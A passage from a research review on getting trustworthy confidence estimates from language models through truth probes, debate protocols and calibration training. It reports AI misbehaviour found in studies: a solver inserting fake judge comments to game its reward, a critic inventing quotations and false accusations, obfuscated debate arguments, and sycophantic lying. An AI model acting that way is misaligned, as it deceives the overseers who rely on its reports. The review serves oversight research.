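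In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in a version of UnifiedQA. They fitted one probe to the part of the model that reads the question and another to the part that produces the answer. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the first probe was much more confident than the second but only 52% accurate, while the second was 98% accurate even though its values bunched around 0.5. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop interpreting these values as probabilities. Burns and colleagues had left calibrating them to future work.

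To turn the scores into probabilities, an overseer would need to know which side means "true". If the probe is 70% accurate, the majority verdict on 15 randomly chosen labeled questions identifies the right side about 95% of the time. The overseer would also need to know how often the probe is right at each score, which takes a larger set of labeled questions. The design of the pairs doesn't help with this, because it guarantees that exactly half of all the statements are true whether the probe's accuracy is 52% or 98%.

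The third is a reason to think the same scale applies to questions nobody can check. Even probes fitted with labels can lose their scale on a new subject. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to trivia questions and tried it on competition mathematics. Its scores still usefully ranked the model's answers by how likely they were to be right, but no longer worked as probabilities.

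### Any feature can pass the test

Calibrating a probe only makes sense if the probe has found truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a low CCS loss does not show this. A probe can achieve a low loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The two values always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible.

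A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 to a pair, changing these to 0.1 and 0.9 leaves the loss unchanged. Someone could do this for any selection of questions and produce any pattern of answers at the same loss. (The theorem uses a corrected loss that treats values near 0 and 1 alike.)

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to represent most of them, and training may never find them. Burns and colleagues could reply that in practice truth is one of the few features a probe is likely to find. So Farquhar and colleagues tested which features it does find, mainly in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters:

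- They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS was supposed to identify whether each review was positive. Its accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead.
- They added the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random, to each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's real sentiment poorly.
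- They gave the model examples in which Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she disliked. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.
- On questions about common misconceptions, instructions to interpret each question literally improved the probes' accuracy. A method that had found the model's knowledge should not need them.

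Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a less striking explanation for the second experiment. The probe may have detected only whether the word at the end of the text matched the word after "Alice thinks it is", not a representation of Alice's beliefs. Either way, it had not found the sentiment of the review.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps to explain why CCS so easily picks up features other than the answer. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each half of the loss separately, on five sets of statements and reviews where CCS works well. Average accuracy was 96% with both terms, 94% with the confidence term alone and 65% with the consistency term alone. A value near 0 or 1 requires a large score, and large scores are easiest to get along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore pulls the probe toward whatever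 is most prominent in the data. Most of the probe's accuracy thus comes from the same term that spoils its calibration, and the logical consistency that motivated CCS contributes little.

One proposed method minimizes inconsistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights, as it does with contrast-consistent search (CCS). Accuracy is about the same as with CCS. The solution also indicates whether a dataset isolates a single contrast between the paired texts, but it cannot show that this contrast is between truth and falsehood.

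### Removing the distractions

A method based on the difference between the two texts of a pair can pick up "Banana" even though the word appears in both. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the normalization step. Suppose that along some direction, the texts ending in "positive" and "negative" differ by 5 when they contain "Banana" and by 3 when they contain "Shed". Normalization subtracts the overall average difference of 4, leaving +1 for every banana pair and −1 for every shed pair. These values perfectly separate the pairs by the wrong feature.

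Their remedy, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalizes each group separately. In the example, this would subtract 5 from the banana pairs and 3 from the shed pairs, which would remove the false signal. The grouping should not depend on truth, because each pair contains one true and one false text and averaging them should cancel the difference. Laurito and colleagues note that this assumption needs further study.

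On Mistral-7B, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% in the random-word test and from 56% to 77% in the Alice test. Probes fitted with labels reached 94% and 85%, respectively. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice disliked companies. On three other models, ordinary CCS was already accurate there, so the original results may overstate how often CCS finds a character's opinion instead of the truth.

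Cluster normalization did not make CCS less sensitive to instructions. On a set of tricky claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt introduced a careful professor, and normalization changed neither figure by more than a point. The labeled probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the relevant information was present in both cases. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports 2026 stress tests in which prominent features unrelated to truth still degraded label-free methods.

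Farquhar and colleagues expect a deeper problem to remain after every such repair, which is that further consistency conditions may not distinguish the model's own beliefs from others it represents. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

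### How far a truth direction reaches

Labels remove some of this ambiguity, but a direction found on one kind of truth may not work on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with probes trained on five kinds of labeled statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. Each probe separated true from false almost perfectly on its own kind (AUROC above 0.95) and worked well on the other four.

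The probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lying. To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then repeated them with a message from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For the second kind, the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so they counted a true statement as the lie because it broke the instructions.

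A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist in the model, and that training on one kind of example finds a mixture that may not carry over. They could predict how well a probe would transfer from a measure of the angle between two probes' weights, w_A and w_B:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B ÷ √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

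The matrix Σ describes how the test activations vary, so the measure gives little weight to directions in which they hardly vary. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which weights all directions equally. But computing it requires fitting a second probe to the new kind of question, which takes labels for those questions. An overseer therefore can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on questions that have no labels.

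Post-training appears to be part of the cause. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Post-training, which makes models more sycophantic, may also make their sycophancy harder to detect with a probe trained on facts.

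The general direction may also play no part in how the model produces answers. When Ying and colleagues added each direction to the smaller model's activations, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Their results also show how well probes separate lies from honest statements, but not whether the probes' values are calibrated.

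### What a model encodes and what it states

Miao and Ungar probed for uncertainty more directly. They found one direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how often it is right and another, almost perpendicular, that tracks the confidence it states. The cosine between the two stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this finding means the two signals share little. It relies on the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues found can hide real similarity. To check for this, Miao and Ungar removed the dimensions in which activations hardly vary, then compared ten directions for each signal. The two sets were still about as far apart as random sets.

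The relationship also depended on the prompt. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were largely opposed.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy signal to correct the model's stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, a probe estimated the model's chance of success, and they shifted its activations along the confidence direction by an amount intended to make its stated confidence match that estimate. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

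Xi and colleagues found a similar gap in a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. Their probe reads the activations between the end of the model's reasoning and the start of its answer. They trained it on 10,000 labelled questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The last column gives the ECE of a constant 73% forecast, which matches the model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

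| Test | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, constant 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

On the three new tests, the stated confidence was no better calibrated than the constant, while the probe's values roughly tracked accuracy. The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. It only weakly distinguished right from wrong among several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65.

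The probe can also supply training targets. Xi and colleagues had the model answer trivia questions, replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's value, and fine-tuned the base model on the results. In one response, the model had named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe's value was 66%. The fine-tuned model's average ECE on the three new tests was 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the original model. An overseer could produce such targets for questions without an answer key, but the model would also learn any error in the probe's scale.

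Training on outcomes can bring out the same kind of signal without a probe. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward equivalent to RLCR's, and the model's ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Their analysis of its activations suggests that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

Some studies find a smaller gap, depending on the measure. In a preregistered comparison, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.037 for an internal signal. But two signals can have similar calibration and still differ greatly in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested a small model that answers questions about images.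 The calibration plots for stated and internal confidence looked alike, although the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. The model stated nearly the same high confidence every time and was usually right.

### What the labels were for

Few of these results are free of labels throughout:

| Result | Labels used to fit the signal? | Other uses of labels |
|---|---|---|
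| Burns and colleagues, CCS | No | Choosing which side means "true" |
| Laurito and colleagues, cluster normalization | No | Choosing which layers to use |
| Ying and colleagues, truth directions | Yes | Choosing the layer and type of probe |
| Miao and Ungar, accuracy direction | Yes, from 50 attempts at each question | Correcting the scale and tuning the adjustment |
| Xi and colleagues, confidence probe | Yes | Choosing the layer |
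| Guo, Gu and colleagues, trained confidence | Yes, in the reward | None needed for the stated number |

The sycophancy labels in Ying and colleagues' data are a partial exception. They record whether the model changed its answer to please the user, which an overseer can observe without knowing the right answer. A probe trained on such labels could flag some dishonest answers to questions the overseer can't check, but it would not estimate the probability that an honest answer is right.

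Labels from checkable questions also don't settle whether a probe tracks what the model believes or what it expects informed people to believe. The two mostly agree on questions that people have already answered correctly, so a probe that tracks either one could fit the labels. Suppose a model internally gives an unsolved conjecture a 90% chance of being true and represents mathematicians as giving it 50%. Two probes that are equally accurate on solved problems could then output 90% and 50%, and the overseer would have no label for the conjecture to help choose between them.

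## Can debate give a judge probabilities worth trusting?

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to follow an argument about it and notice when one side has no reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a training method based on this idea in 2018, called debate. Two models argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides who won. The verdict sets both debaters' rewards, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

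*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a computer program, which an expert would need a long time to review. In a debate, a second model claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second replies that one step calls a library function that works differently than the first model claims, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code. Irving and colleagues proved that with ideal play, a judge with limited computing power can settle problems much too large for her to solve alone.

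After hearing both sides of a debate, a judge gives a probability that the answer is right. An overseer can train the model's confidence by using this probability in place of ground truth in a Brier-score reward. Since this reward teaches the model to predict the judge's beliefs, it helps only if those beliefs are well calibrated after a debate. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A judge who hears only the model's defense might put it at 90%, and the model would learn to write "90%". If an opponent's objections lower her estimate to 60%, the model learns to write "60%".

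The judge also has to be calibrated on each kind of question separately. If she is overconfident about history and underconfident about mathematics, the two errors can cancel out in her overall calibration. But the model can distinguish the subjects, so it will learn both errors.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate relies on an opponent who can point to the flaw in a false argument. Barnes showed in 2020 that this can be impossible even when both debaters know a flaw exists. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated.

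Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent has to choose one range to challenge. The dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. The opponent knows that a factor exists but not where, so it will probably end up challenging a range that has none. The judge then sees a false claim survive every challenge, which gives her a reason to become more confident in it.

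This is more than a theoretical possibility. Such arguments came up without prompting in Barnes's experiments.

### Giving each part of an argument a probability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published their solution, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover's first reward is larger if this probability favors its answer.
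2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, which together imply a probability for the whole claim. If this differs from its earlier number in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
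4. The prover picks one of the parts, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that part as the claim.
5. Once a part is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains or loses the difference between this verdict (1 or 0) and the estimator's probability in the same way.

Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that gets caught late loses more than it gained earlier.

Now suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts that must all be true. One part is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 90% probability and still give the whole claim 0%, because it knows that one of the ten is false. If the prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

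0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover does no better by saying that 90% is too high. If the estimator had given each part 99%, the prover could have said "too high" and gained 0.1 × 0.99 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on average. The prover can therefore gain from the estimator's miscalibration, but not from hiding a flaw it can't find itself.

By the main theorem, an honest prover that can answer every part of a suitable argument earns at least a certain positive reward, whatever the estimator does. The theorem also states that for every prover, some estimator needing only moderately more computation limits the prover's average reward to about that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so the prover does best by answering correctly.

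A suitable argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 20 of 30 studies did. At least five of those 20 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, an average of 0.2 are wrong, so the chance that five or more are wrong is at most 0.2/5 = 4%, which gives ρ = 4.

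A proof with 20 steps that must all hold has ρ = 20, because doubts of 1% about each step can add up to 20% doubt about the conclusion. A dishonest estimator could spread the supposed error evenly across the steps, giving each one a 95% probability while calling the conclusion certainly false. Even if the proof is correct, each step's estimate is off by only five points, so the prover has little to gain from challenging it. The protocol can't distinguish this case from a proof with a hidden flaw, and it rejects both. This prevents a dishonest prover from winning with a fragile argument, but an honest prover may lose if it has no other kind. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

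The guarantee has several limits:

- It holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's probabilities have to look right only to the prover. If neither model can detect an error, the theorem doesn't remove it.
- The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that uses the correct answers at every step. It shows that a good estimator exists, but an overseer without those answers can't follow the same procedure to train one.
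- The bound on the estimator's extra computation grows more than eightfold with each added part, so each claim can have only a few parts.
- The last step assumes that the person's verdict on the simple claim is correct.

The theory is also still changing. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

In an early experiment that failed, Guan and Hou (2026, *When Debate Fails*) trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long passages. Both were based on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger models judged the final claims. The estimator was trained to minimize its Brier score and the prover to find the estimator's mistakes. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only problem, because gradient-based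 training may not reach the equilibrium at which the incentives favor honesty. An experiment with such small models can't establish that, but it does show that the theorem doesn't guarantee successful training.

### Are people calibrated after a debate?

Most early experiments measured only whether judges picked the right answer. In a common design, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can quote from it to a judge who hasn't. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Debate beat consultancy in experiments of this kind in 2023 and 2024, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters helped further. Gains were smaller when the judge could see all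 the material, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding quotes rather than better reasoning.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) measured judges' calibration in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a hypothetical judge who makes the same choices but always states the group's accuracy as her confidence.

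| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate improved the judges' Brier score, while consultancy made it much worse. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer. But after debates, the judges still would have scored better by stating 70% every time. They were overconfident, especially when they stated more than 80%. The higher accuracy alone would have improved a constant forecast's score by more than half as much as debate improved the judges' score. A model trained to match these judges would learn some of their overconfidence.

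*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) points in the same direction, although it didn't score calibration directly. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for them. Each of the 507 participants judged one debate or consultancy. The table compares accuracy with average confidence in the two basic conditions.

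| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |

The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so 68 doesn't strictly mean 68%. If the ratings are read as percentages, debate reduced overconfidence from about 17 points to 10, while consultancy raised it from 6 points to 25. Across a larger group of people who had read debates, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Confidence after a debate is therefore somewhat useful for deciding which judgments to trust, but the high-confidence judgments were still overconfident.

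In both experiments, judges chose between two assigned positions. In practice, a judge will often know which answer the model prefers and expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation. In its first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

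Recchia and colleagues collected probabilities in the first experiment, but their main findings are about accuracy and changes in confidence, not calibration. A demanding baseline for their setup would be a judge who accepts every answer and always states 75%. To beat it, debate has to help the judge identify the 25% of answers that are wrong.

### When the judge only says right or wrong

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of judgments, so the judge will usually be a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps weaker models reach better verdicts. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the defense. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all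 with known answers.

They measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, defense only | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
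| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its opinion. Rounds of argument after the critic's first message made almost no difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds mathematics problems, describes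 the condition as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

Carro and colleagues also found mixed results for model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Many of the larger judges probably knew the facts already, so debate could not help them much.

Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of right-or-wrong verdicts, which is not enough to train calibrated confidence. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a model can't tell which of its answers the judge will get wrong, then an answer with a probability p of being right has a probability

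v = p × s + (1 − p) × f

of being accepted. A model trained with the Brier score on these verdicts will learn to state v instead of p. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, it will state 50% when its real chance is 20%, and 90% when it is certain. In the three successful pairs, debate cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 7 to 10 points. Lowering f from 0.4 to 0.32 would bring the 50% down to 44%, which is better but still far from 20%.

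An overseer can recover the real probability p from the model's stated probability v using p = (v − f)/(s − f), where s and f are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. But she can measure s and f only on questions she can check, and they may differ on harder ones. Suppose she measures s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, but on harder questions the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers while s stays the same. The model will learn to state 66% for an answer with a 20% chance of being right, and the formula will convert that to 52%. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and judge on the kind of question they will be used for, but that also requires known answers.

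### Is the truth easier to defend?

The case for training with debate rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent under questioning, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one flaw. In Carro and colleagues' human experiment, 21% of judges moved from a wrong answer to the right one during a debate, and only 4% moved the other way. But those debaters weren't trained against their judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would make debaters better at finding the truth or only at winning.

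*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a length-limited critique, written by the model being trained in a second role. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. Training did not use the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to see what the judge missed.

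In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also lasted much longer.

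The solver learned to give correct answers even when it was instructed to give wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

The critic's behavior is less encouraging. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it earned no reward for conceding. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations. Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate, although the solver wrote in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

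In another test, they used correct answers to train the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. A model that can learn to recognize the truth may still have trouble convincing a weaker judge of it.

Kenton and colleagues' main results don't test whether the share of eight votes can be read as a probability, so that six votes out of eight mean a 75% chance of being right. In the baseline, the average share rose during training while accuracy fell, so a given share clearly stopped meaning the same thing. An overseer who trained the model's confidence on this share would have made the model more confident as it became less accurate. Debate slowed the change, at least in mathematics, where an error is relatively easy to point out. The values of s and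 f in the formula above would change in the same way, so measurements from the start of training would go out of date.

Using several judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven model judges discuss a debate afterwards. When the panel was made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. For people, the best results came from independent votes weighted by confidence, which raised the accuracy of three-person groups from 46% to 65%.

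The debaters' own confidence is a poor guide for the judge. When a model debates a copy of itself under equal conditions, each side should give itself a 50% chance of winning, but *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that models give themselves better odds. This error can be detected without an answer key. A theoretical paper, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), proposes that advisers try to settle their disagreement instead of always opposing each other. It proves that this gives a sufficiently weak judge more accurate answers than debate does, because such a judge can do little better than guess between two opposing arguments. But the proof assumes that the advisers are already well calibrated, which is what the overseer hoped to achieve through training.

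## Does calibration learned on checkable questions hold on other questions?

Most of the methods in the last six sections need some checkable questions, if only to show that a given vote share or probe score means an 80% chance of being right. An overseer could skip these methods, train a model's confidence on checkable questions with a method such as RLCR, and rely on that confidence for all other questions. Researchers test how well this works on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, called out-of-domain questions.

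### New subjects

The smallest change from the training questions is to keep the subject and alter the evidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA questions after removing relevant paragraphs from most of them. On new questions with the same kinds of gap, the model got 44% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08. On the original questions, which include all their paragraphs, it got 62% right, with an ECE of 0.03. A model that always stated 44% confidence would have had an ECE of 0.18 on the original questions, so this model's confidence must have risen as the evidence improved.

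The researchers then tested the model on six datasets about other subjects. The last column of the table shows the ECE of a constant forecast of 62%, which is the model's accuracy on HotpotQA.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, base model | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, constant 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
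| GPQA (expert science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average of the six new subjects | 56% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

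RLCR's average error on new subjects is 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training, but this is seven times its error on HotpotQA. The constant forecast does almost as well, averaging 0.24, and no other constant gets below 0.23. Replacing near-certainty with any mid-range confidence would therefore have produced most of RLCR's improvement over correctness-only training.

The model's confidence varied with the subject, but too little. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If nearly all its calibration errors were overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence rose by only about 15 points between the two tests, while its accuracy rose by 79. The training made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA, where the base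 model had been almost perfectly calibrated because it was very confident and usually right.

Training on mathematics carried over less well to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the mathematics-trained model had an ECE of 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the base model, and its AUROC was 0.52. It was less overconfident than the base model, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

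One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud). The correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, for a Brier penalty of 1. A model trained with RLCR also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, after noting that the person was not well known in the field. Its penalty was 0.06.

Other habits can carry over with calibration. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of uncertainty analysis before the mathematics training, its average accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without this step. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 50%.

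### What helps confidence transfer?

The separate classifier that nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA generalized less well to the new subjects. Its ECE was 0.24, close to RLCR's 0.21, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58, while RLCR's barely changed. A linear probe on the model's activations did worse, with an ECE of 0.38. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for RLCR's advantage: the model analyzes its uncertainty in writing, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves during training, and it produces both the answer and the confidence.

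Telling the RLCR model to skip its analysis raised its average ECE on new subjects from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. As on HotpotQA, the reward mattered more than the analysis. In another experiment, the correctness-only model received further training on just its analysis and confidence. Its ECE on new subjects was then 0.25, but its AUROC was only 0.57. Learning to answer and to state confidence together may therefore help with discrimination, though the correctness-only model may also have been a poor starting point.

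Finlay and colleagues found that the choice of training target can matter more on new subjects than on familiar ones. They compared CALIBER, which trains one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after it, with a version that swaps the two estimates' targets. All the models in the table were trained on mathematics. The table shows the ECE of the estimate made after reasoning, or of RLCR's single estimate.

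| Model and method | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER with swapped targets | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER with swapped targets | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.256 | 0.536 |
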